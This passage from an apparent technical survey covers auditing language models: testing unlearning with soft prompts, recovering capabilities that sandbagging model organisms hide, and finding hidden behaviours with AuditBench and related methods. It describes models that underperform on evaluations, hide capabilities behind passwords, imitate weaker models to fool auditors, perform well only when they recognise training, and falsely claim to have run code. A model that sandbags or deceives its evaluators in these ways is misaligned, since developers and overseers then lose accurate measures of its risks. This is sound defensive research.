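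Feng and colleagues tested their suspicion on a small Llama model. They trained one copy on the whole biology test until it overfitted, used seven questions to search for a prompt on that copy, and then gave the prompt to an ordinary copy. The ordinary copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt might instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had or handle the format better. Searching for a prompt on the ordinary copy with the same seven questions would have helped separate these explanations.

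The answer format mattered in another of their tests. With an optimised prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when they looked only at which answer letter the model assigned the highest probability, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Someone who wanted to use the forgotten information would need the written answer.

### Measured capacities

Researchers have measured how much of a vector's theoretical capacity a model can use. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered the vectors of the first few tokens of a random text, just after the embedding layer, to make a model continue with a random sequence of tokens. This is a soft prompt in all but name. The longest sequence that the attack could force about half the time followed a simple rule:

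t = κ f a / n

Here a is the number of vectors the attacker controls, f is the share of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of different texts that the same change must work on, each with its own target. The constant κ depends on the model. For a 70-million-weight Pythia model it was 24, so one vector could force about 24 tokens. Fort needed about eight hard tokens to force one token, so a vector could force roughly 200 times as many tokens as a hard token could. A better text search would narrow the gap, because Fort chose the hard tokens one at a time without revising earlier choices.

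Vectors have this advantage because of their size. They were less efficient per bit than hard tokens. Controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of input with a vector, compared with about 8 with text.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained vectors to make a model reproduce a given text. The two studies used some of the same models, so one can check them against each other. The table gives the number of tokens that a single vector could produce:

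| Model | Random tokens (Fort) | Random words (Kuratov and colleagues) | Book text (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 | 80 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 119 or 128 | 139 | 160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | – | 316 | 512 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 792 | 1,568 |

Fort gives two values for Pythia-1.4B because one estimate includes experiments that changed only part of each vector. The two studies agree to within a factor of two, which is close given that random words are easier to predict than random tokens and the criteria for success differed. Kuratov and colleagues' figures are slightly generous because they count a text as reproduced if the model gets 99% of the tokens right, and they give the model the correct preceding tokens at every position. When a model writes freely, one wrong token can make everything after it wrong too.

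In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector supplied between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, about 7% of its theoretical capacity. That is well above the 983 bits that Chen and colleagues forced with one vector and the 2,622 bits in a 400-character string, so their ten vectors were probably far more than the task required. More vectors hold more text, and Kuratov and colleagues fitted 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors with Llama-3.2-1B.

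Their most important result for auditors is that a vector held about as much text from old books as from fan fiction. The models had probably seen the books in training, but not the fan fiction, which went online after October 2024. This agrees with the TOFU results of Chen and colleagues, in which the number of vectors needed did not depend on whether the model had seen the answers. The comparison doesn't rule out that familiarity helps, since a model may retain very little of a book word for word after seeing it once in training.

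### Controls for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has really forgotten a set of facts about invented novelists, such as that one novelist's mother repaired clocks.

The most useful control is to run the same search on a model that never saw the material. Soft prompts rarely work on a different model, so the evaluator has to train new ones for the control model, with the same settings and the same number of replies per question. If the unlearned model gets 30% of the answers right and the control model gets 9%, then guessing, answer forcing and patterns in the questions can account for roughly 9 points, and the remaining 21 need another explanation.

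The ideal control would be a copy of the model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this the gold standard in classical unlearning but computationally infeasible for modern language models. It is feasible if fine-tuning added the facts, because the evaluator only has to repeat the fine-tuning without them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses such models as a control on TOFU, in a test that uses a model's replies to predict which questions belong to the forgotten set. A model that never saw that set should score 0.5, the level of chance, and the results at all three model sizes were consistent with this. For facts from pretraining, an evaluator can add invented facts to the data before training or compare the model with an older one of similar ability. A benchmark's invented facts work as a control only on models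 trained before the benchmark came out.

Training soft prompts to produce random strings shows how much text the search can force without help from the model's knowledge. If three vectors can force a random string with as many bits as the answer, forcing the answer with three vectors is no evidence that the model knows it. False answers of the same form as the true ones make a closer comparison than random characters. The evaluator could train some soft prompts towards a true answer, "She repaired clocks", and others towards a false one, "She baked bread". If the true answers consistently needed fewer vectors or fewer updates than the false ones, and a model that never saw the facts showed no such difference, the unlearned model would probably have kept some trace of them.

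**A target that leaves out the answer** rules out direct answer forcing. Using the same opening for every question, as in the TOFU experiment of Schwinn and colleagues, is safer than using a separate one for each, because a question-specific opening might contain a hint. The evaluator should also place the opening at the start of the model's reply without the soft prompt, because the opening alone may be enough to get an answer. To keep the answers from entering by another route, the evaluator should decide in advance when to stop training and how many replies to collect, and the search should not use the model from before unlearning.

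Even when the answer is left out, a model can get it right by guessing or making up a reply. The never-exposed model gives an estimate of how often this happens.

Testing **one universal prompt on held-out questions** rules out that the prompt has stored their answers, as long as those answers can't be worked out from the ones used in training. Sharing a prompt across questions also leaves less room for each answer. By Fort's rule, a vector that can force 24 tokens after one text can force only three after each of eight texts. But this limit is a much weaker safeguard than the held-out test, because one vector in a current model can hold a great many short answers. Holding out questions also makes it safer to train the prompt towards real answers. In the conference version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues trained soft prompts to continue passages from the Harry Potter books and found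 that the prompts helped Llama 3 8B continue passages not used in training.

A prompt can still learn patterns that the training and test questions share. Feng and colleagues found such patterns in a multiple-choice version of TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, released before TOFU, on some of the questions, and it got better at held-out ones about other invented people. It can't have had any information about those people, so it must have learned patterns in the questions. A soft prompt might do the same, so the held-out test also needs the never-exposed model. Scoring written answers as well as multiple-choice letters would catch some of these cases.

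**A cap on prompt length and training steps** limits how much the search can supply. Feng and colleagues propose that auditors state an "injection budget" for this purpose. The evaluator must cap both, because more training can replace more vectors. Chen and colleagues needed three vectors on average with 3,000 updates, but only one or two with 10,000. With hard prompts, a cap on length can be strict enough to rule out answer forcing, since four tokens carry at most 60 bits. With soft prompts it can't do so on its own, as even one vector can hold a page of text. The cap then mainly ensures that every model in the comparison gets the same treatment. (Limited-parameter fine-tuning, which a later section covers, needs a similar cap.)

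The evaluator should also run the search on the model from before unlearning, to check that the search can find the facts when they are certainly there. With an answer-free target and held-out questions, the results can then be read as follows:

| Before unlearning | After unlearning | Never saw the material | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | High score | Low score | Knowledge survived the unlearning |
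| High score | High score | High score | Guessing or patterns in the questions |
| High score | Low score | Low score | The search found no surviving knowledge |
| Low score | Low score | Low score | The search is too weak to tell |

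## Recovering a capability that a model conceals

Tests of unlearning look for something that a model was supposed to lose. In a capability evaluation, the concern is instead that a model may sandbag, doing a task badly when it is being tested even though it can do it well. Developers choose safeguards partly based on scores on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer systems, so a model that sandbags could end up with too few safeguards. The tester knows which capability to measure and can write questions for it, but can't tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the ability or is concealing it.

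If nothing a tester tries raises the score, the same doubt applies to the methods, which may simply be too weak. To find out which methods work, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know, so they build one. They call a model with a deliberately trained hidden property a model organism. (The next section turns to AuditBench and other tests in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for.)

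### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid capabilities behind a password. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the password was present and a much weaker one when it was absent:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

Here x is a problem and D is the training set. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the problem came with a wrong password, such as a few chess moves, so that the model wouldn't treat any odd text as the password.

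The password provides a ground truth for measuring how much of the hidden capability a method recovers. Suppose a locked model solves 60% of coding problems with the password and 10% without it, and a tester who doesn't have the password gets the score up to 45%. The tester's method has recovered 35 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 70%. Nobody could calculate this for an ordinary model, because its full score would be unknown.

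This only works if the password doesn't help with the problems themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as possessing a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the capability. For example, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. This distinction is close to the one between elicitation and answer forcing. A fixed sentence with no information about any problem clearly elicits a capability rather than supplying it.

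### How few demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers without the password. For code and maths, the answers came from GPT-4, since a real evaluator wouldn't have the strong model's own answers.

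On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Each fine-tuning run on the long-answer tasks took about an hour on one GPU, which is little compute by the standards of safety testing.

The demonstrations have to be good. When they came from Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations they got. This is a problem for evaluating models that are better than any available teacher.

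Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area often unlocked abilities in others. Training on one branch of maths restored the rest, even in a model with a different password for each branch. Surprisingly, training on the weak model's answers also raised the score slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the gain from fine-tuning may therefore come from disrupting the password lock, although Greenblatt and colleagues estimate that this part is small.

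If nobody can write good answers but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning is an alternative. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, a program selected the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. Fifty rounds recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. The method did worse on maths, because the weak model that the locked one imitated produced few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, but training on demonstrations still worked, only slightly less efficiently. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail on a model that never gets an answer right by accident, even if demonstrations can still recover the hidden capability.

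### Prompts, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij et al., 2025) compared three ways of recovering a locked capability: written prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations as it runs. It also introduced a tougher model organism, made by adding circuit-breaking to a password-locked model. This training diverts the model's activations whenever the password is missing.

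*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the findings of Hofstätter and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning recovered the capability but steering failed. On code, the harder test, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

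Later tests on the models they released make the picture less tidy. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, got these accuracies, in per cent, on two versions of Mistral, an open model:

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
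|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the reply | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

Both kinds of prompt easily beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which shows that fine-tuning had failed to recover a capability the models had. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs for full fine-tuning of the base model. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues trained on few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. When Niyigaba and colleagues instead trained small adjustments to selected attention heads, accuracy rose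 to about 52% on both password-locked models.

Prompts aren't dependable either. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed ordinary models to do badly on MMLU and then added five worked examples. Accuracy rose from 27% to 73% for Qwen3-32B but fell from 24% to 16% for Mistral-24B. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model should try both fine-tuning and prompting.

Le and colleagues also overturned part of the verdict on steering. Their method sets an activation to a chosen value instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

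h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

Here h is an activation vector, v is a unit vector that separates the model's honest activations from its sandbagging ones, and t is the value of h · v when the model is honest. In one small Qwen model, h · v was −28 with the lock on and 68 with it off, and accuracy jumped when h · v passed roughly 31, about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Setting h · v to zero, which is below that point, recovered only about a third of the hidden performance on average, while setting it to t recovered 98%.

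The method recovered between 94% and 101% across eleven password-locked models, about the same as fine-tuning, and 94% and 99% on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. But it requires knowing t, which Le and colleagues measured by giving the model its password. An auditor wouldn't have that password. A handful of examples of the model behaving honestly is enough, and they can come from a harmless task, but when the researchers tried to do without the password altogether, they recovered only about 28%.

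On the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when Le and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% when they required coherent text.

### A test in which the auditors did not know which models were sandbagging

All these researchers knew that their models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, tested auditors who didn't know this in advance. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, coding, hard science questions, noughts and crosses, and "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find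 a hidden string.

Two of the five models were sandbagging, both of them versions of Llama 3.3 70B:

- Cedar did badly on many tasks unless three special tokens came at the start of the input.
- Oak did badly only on capture-the-flag tasks. Its "password" was the layout of the list of tools: an indentation of two spaces unlocked it, while the usual four spaces did not.

The other three models did not conceal a capability, but they had unusual traits. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the answer options, habits that the red team had also given Oak. Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 300 added layers that did nothing, so it looked like a very large model with suspiciously poor results.

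For the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but they couldn't train the models or compute gradients. The second phase gave them 80 person-hours with training allowed. The table gives their final probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
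| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The numbers probably exaggerate their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on every sandbagging model to win.)

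Cedar was hard to catch because the red team trained it for the final game to match the token probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, so it made mistakes that a weaker model really makes. In an earlier practice game, one model had been trained on answers that another model was told to get wrong. Its errors looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two, and the blue team caught it by reading transcripts.

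Prompting misled the blue team, which tried sixteen system prompts, including psalms and orders to fail, reasoning that a psalm should not improve an honest model's performance. Some honest models did improve, and Cedar gained less from the prompts than Yew did.

The blue team also used probes, small classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether it is being honest or deceptive. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, and relying on them would have improved the team's guesses. The team gave them little weight because Baobab's double negatives also caused high readings. On Oak, the probes gave no higher readings when the model was sandbagging than when it had its password.

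### Why a jump in the score does not prove sandbagging

The blue team changed its mind about Cedar after training it. For each task, they took one correct answer by Claude Opus 4, fine-tuned the model on that answer for up to 64 passes, and kept the version that did best on the evaluation. Taylor and colleagues report that this fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model, of which there were two. They trained Oak on a capture-the-flag demonstration only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time.

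These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, before and after training on one demonstration. Llama 3.1 8B was a reference model that the blue team knew to be honest, and Llama 3.3 70B is the unmodified original of Cedar and Oak.

| Model | Task | Before | After | With password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Reasoning puzzles | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Cedar | Science questions | 37 | 54 | 45 |
| Cedar | Capture the flag | 31 | 59 | 58 |
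| Oak | Capture the flag | 28 | 64 | 41 |
| Baobab | Science questions | 55 | 65 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning puzzles | 61 | 71 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Capture the flag | 57 | 63 | – |
| Baobab | Noughts and crosses | 28 | 98 | – |
| Maple | Noughts and crosses | 5 | 59 | – |

This worked very well for recovering a capability, since both sandbagging models ended at or above the level they reached with the password. It was much less reliable for detecting concealment. The two honest models in the middle of the table each gained ten points on ordinary tasks, and the blue team went on suspecting Baobab because of it. The gains at noughts and crosses were enormous because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

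The size of the jump is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding. Oak gained 36 points from training but only 13 from its password. Some of the difference is probably ordinary improvement, because the original Llama gained six points on the same task. Training may also have repaired damage done by the red team, since Oak with its password scored 41% and the original 57%. The procedure also kept the best of six versions, one of them untrained, so chance could produce an apparent gain but never a loss.

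An evaluator could subtract the gain of a comparable honest model, much as the never-exposed model works as a control for unlearning. But an honest model of similar ability is hard to find. Taylor and colleagues found that even the gains from prompts became informative once they could compare each sandbagging model with the original model the red team had made it from. An outside auditor would seldom have that original.

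Training on other tasks didn't solve the problem. Training Cedar on a demonstration from most of the tasks raised its scores on the rest, consistent with the results of Greenblatt and colleagues. But training Oak on demonstrations of coding or reasoning didn't improve its capture-the-flag scores, so the blue team became less suspicious of Oak, even though their suspicion was correct. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because its locked models were underperforming on the tasks in the demonstrations. Oak was already doing its best on coding and reasoning, so the training had no concealment to undo. An evaluator therefore needs at least one demonstration of each kind of task that matters.

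The difficulty of detecting sandbagging matters less to a developer who only needs an accurate score. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on demonstrations before a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging, because the training also corrects for unintentional underperformance.

### What kind of access did the work

Weight updates were the most dependable part of white-box access in these studies. Reading activations helped a little in the auditing game, through the probes, and a great deal in the experiments of Le and colleagues, who had an honest reference. None of the three main studies seems to have used input gradients to train a soft prompt or to run GCG.

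Someone could in principle repeat what the blue team did through a fine-tuning service that accepts a single example and allows many passes over it. But the team also tuned the learning rate by hand for each model and compared several saved versions, and a service may not offer either option.

These studies therefore lack a comparison with trained soft prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Taylor and colleagues list no soft prompt among their methods, and *The Elicitation Game*, as Le and colleagues describe it, compared written prompts, steering and fine-tuning. Nordby partially reversed chat tuning in TinyLlama with a soft prompt, which suggests that soft prompts might also recover a concealed capability, but TinyLlama did not have a locked capability.

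Le and colleagues ran the closest test. They built their own circuit-broken model and trained a single soft prompt for all the questions, which recovered at most 2% of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning the same model recovered at most 19%, so this was an unusually hard case and doesn't show how soft prompts compare with fine-tuning on an ordinary lock. Le and colleagues also note that vectors trained separately for each input have defeated circuit-breaking in other researchers' tests of refusal.

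Password-locked models would suit the missing experiment because, for some of them, a working soft prompt is certain to exist. Cedar's password is three tokens at the start of the input, so the embeddings of those tokens unlock it. If a search with three or more vectors in that position failed, it would have missed a solution that exists. (A working soft prompt may not exist for Oak, because its password is a change of layout throughout the list of tools.) The search might find no gradient to follow, as with any exact phrase, but fine-tuning on one demonstration was enough to remove the lock, which suggests that there may be many ways to unlock the model.

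An evaluator could train a soft prompt and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations, then score both on new questions. The evaluator could also run the same soft prompt search on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Cedar imitates, to measure how much a prompt can add when there is no hidden capability to recover. The Institute has released its model organisms, so anyone with enough computing power could run these tests.

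### Models that conceal for reasons of their own

Both Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. A password lock can be a simple rule that a model learns late in training, when it already has the capability. When Greenblatt et al. trained very small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

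Le and colleagues also found that recovery depended on how the concealment arose. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Setting activations to the values they take when the model answers honestly still recovered nearly all of the capability on multiple-choice questions. But in a version that wrote out its answers, in three of four cases no such edit restored the capability without spoiling the text. A direction found in models told to underperform recovered almost nothing in password-locked ones, so an auditor can't assume that what works on one kind of concealment will work on another.

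A model that sandbags for its own reasons might be easier to catch if it has to work out in writing when to fail, because its reasoning may contain evidence. Cedar and Oak didn't need to do this because their policies were trained in. But such a model might also resist training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well whenever it recognises training, so that training has nothing to correct, and sandbags elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, a model could also fail so consistently that there are no good answers to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. The random-token models of Greenblatt and colleagues show that this would work, though training on demonstrations solved the problem there. For open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write a demonstration that is known to be correct.

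## Finding a hidden behaviour the auditor cannot name in advance

Soft prompt training and GCG both need a target, which an auditor can't provide if they suspect that a model has some unwanted behaviour but don't know which. The model might flatter people, favour one country, or behave oddly only with users from a certain company. The auditor has to find the behaviour by exploring, or guess it and test the guess.

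### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for this kind of exploring on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some get more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and still others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while behaving normally with everyone else.

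Each behaviour has four models, each trained differently. Half of the 56 models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated their behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to. For half of the models they used supervised fine-tuning on replies with the confession edited out. For the rest they used KTO, which also penalises the original confession, and these models confessed less often than the others.

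Once human auditors know the answers, as the blue team did after the sandbagging game, they can't repeat such a test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of the ten correct. The experiment had 16 runs for each model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 11,648 in total.

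| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of the same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

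The three best tools are black-box, meaning they only send and receive text. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a raw document. User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of a reply, and prefilling supplies the first words of the reply. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes many varied inputs and the agent receives all the results. These tools still require control over the format around the text, which an ordinary chat service may not give.

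Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. Assisted text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on those models, probably because they had learned the behaviour as text to continue. On the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like future frontier models, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often a real audit would succeed. A real auditor would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

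Five of the configurations were white-box. Two used steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and one derived from prefills that had produced confessions. The other three read activations and turned them into something the agent could interpret:

- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that often have a recognisable meaning.
- The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they already favour.
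- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with supervised fine-tuning. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the KTO models. The researchers developed the tools on 12 of the models without KTO, which may partly explain this pattern.

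Results varied more in individual cases. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. On one of the easier models, ordinary chat found it in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8, the activation oracle in 14, and two of the assisted text tools in 15. For the model that is positive only towards Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped, but assisted user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. When the model wrote user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed that up. The reading tools took their activations from 50 generic questions, which probably never triggered this behaviour.

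AuditBench's white-box tools read or steered activations. None trained a soft prompt or ran a gradient search over text, and either would have required a target. AuditBench therefore doesn't show that access to a model's internals is of little use in general.

### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues expected some tools to do better, because the tools' output clearly contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. They call this shortfall the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

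Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents with prefilling often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The assisted versions did much better than the plain ones because they use the tool for the agent.

A tool can also distract the auditor. Petri turns short instructions into long conversations that probe a model, and its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions themselves, and half of those agents asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat, but they found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards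 honesty did more damage, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have.

Even good evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets much more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

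All three problems lie partly with the agent, Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the advantage of assisted tools may shrink as agents improve. A stronger agent might also get more from the white-box tools, so the ranking in the table could change. However, the test could be too easy because the researchers trained in each behaviour deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops over the whole of training.

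### Searching for text that sets the behaviour off

An auditor who can name a broad kind of behaviour can search for prompts that produce it. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, did this on six open-weight models and published over 175,000 transcripts, grouped into more than 1,300 patterns. They named the behaviours in advance, under headings such as misinformation or misreporting what the model has done, but they couldn't predict which ordinary-looking messages would produce them. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat.

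Simply talking to the model is a slow way to find such cases. For *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark of rare behaviours, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion replies from a model with 0.8 billion weights. They collected 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, so that even a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times.

Chowdhury and colleagues used two faster methods. One generates and tests a large number of prompts, and the other evolves prompts towards the behaviour. They call the second method white-box, but it may need less access than that. Xun and colleagues credit them with a score for choosing between candidate prompts, which is, in its simplest form:

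score = log(h / m) + average of [log p(y) − log q(y)]

Here h of the m sampled replies show the behaviour, and the average runs over those h replies. Reply y has probability q(y) with the candidate prompt and p(y) without it. The first term rewards a prompt that produces the behaviour often. The second penalises replies that would be very improbable without the prompt, such as gibberish that happens to contain a swear word. The full version also pulls averages based on few replies towards the general average, so that a prompt can't score highly by luck. The score uses token probabilities but no weights or gradients. If the evolving search needs nothing else from the model, it is grey-box under the definitions used so far.

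Of the four scores Xun and colleagues compared, this one was the best at choosing system prompts whose replies resembled the model's natural examples of a behaviour, but the resemblance was still poor. Prompts stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Only fine-tuning on real examples did better, and it took more than a million runs. A prompt found by search can therefore show that a behaviour is possible but misrepresent how it usually looks.

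The judge also needed correcting, because an early rubric from Chowdhury and colleagues led it to count advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People then labelled transcripts by hand, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts matched their labels. The researchers also sampled many replies to each successful prompt to measure how often the behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all.

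OpenAI looks for failures it can't name in advance by having AI judges review millions of real conversations. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models. With this method, an auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour or have access to the weights, but does need usage logs, and can find a problem only after users have encountered it.

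### Fine-tuning a limited share of the parameters

An auditor may suspect a behaviour but be unable to find a prompt that confirms it. Fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour would make almost any model show it, so success would not show that the model already had it, as with answer forcing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes training only a small random share of the parameters. A model that already shows the behaviour in some situations may need only a small change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch.

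The procedure is short:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them for 100 steps, updating only a share p of the trainable parameters. Repeat for several values of p, including 100%.
3. Have a language model score how strongly each version shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Do the same with a control, either a model that lacks the behaviour or examples of a behaviour that the model is thought to lack.

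Kane and colleagues divide each score by the score after full fine-tuning:

R(p) = e(p) / e(100%)

where e(p) is the behaviour score after training a share p. If a model scores 40 with 5% of the parameters and 50 with all of them, R is 0.8.

The first experiments used five small models built to misbehave only when the system prompt said nobody would review the replies. One failed to mention obvious dangers in the user's plans. Ten standard attacks, five of them prefills, did not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Limited fine-tuning did, even though the training examples never included the trigger. For most behaviours, the difference was largest when 3% to 10% of the parameters were trainable. With too few, neither the misbehaving model nor the control learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour.

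A harder test used seven AuditBench models, all versions of the smaller Qwen3-14B. They had been trained on conversations and then with KTO, a combination on which nearly every tool had failed in the main AuditBench experiment. The examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, they contained dismissals of safety checks inside companies and calls for rapid deployment. Training 10% to 20% of the parameters in a small add-on (LoRA) distinguished the seven models from the original Qwen. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they already knew roughly what to look for, whereas the investigator agent had to work that out itself.

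The most interesting tests use behaviours that nobody trained in on purpose. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that produce this, but none that made the model lash out at users, after roughly a million attempts, or recommend hard drugs, after roughly 920,000. On Kane and colleagues' test prompts, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 for each of the three behaviours before fine-tuning. With 5% of the add-on's parameters trainable, R was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared with 10% trainable, and recommending drugs with 15%.

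The two methods agree, although one changes the text and the other changes the weights. But the comparison covers only three behaviours, and a random ranking would put the right one first a third of the time. Another possible explanation is that Qwen had less to unlearn for the invented code runs, since safety training probably suppresses false claims about running code less strongly than anger or drug advice. The examples also came from different models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the invented code runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the others. Running the same three datasets on a model that doesn't invent code runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

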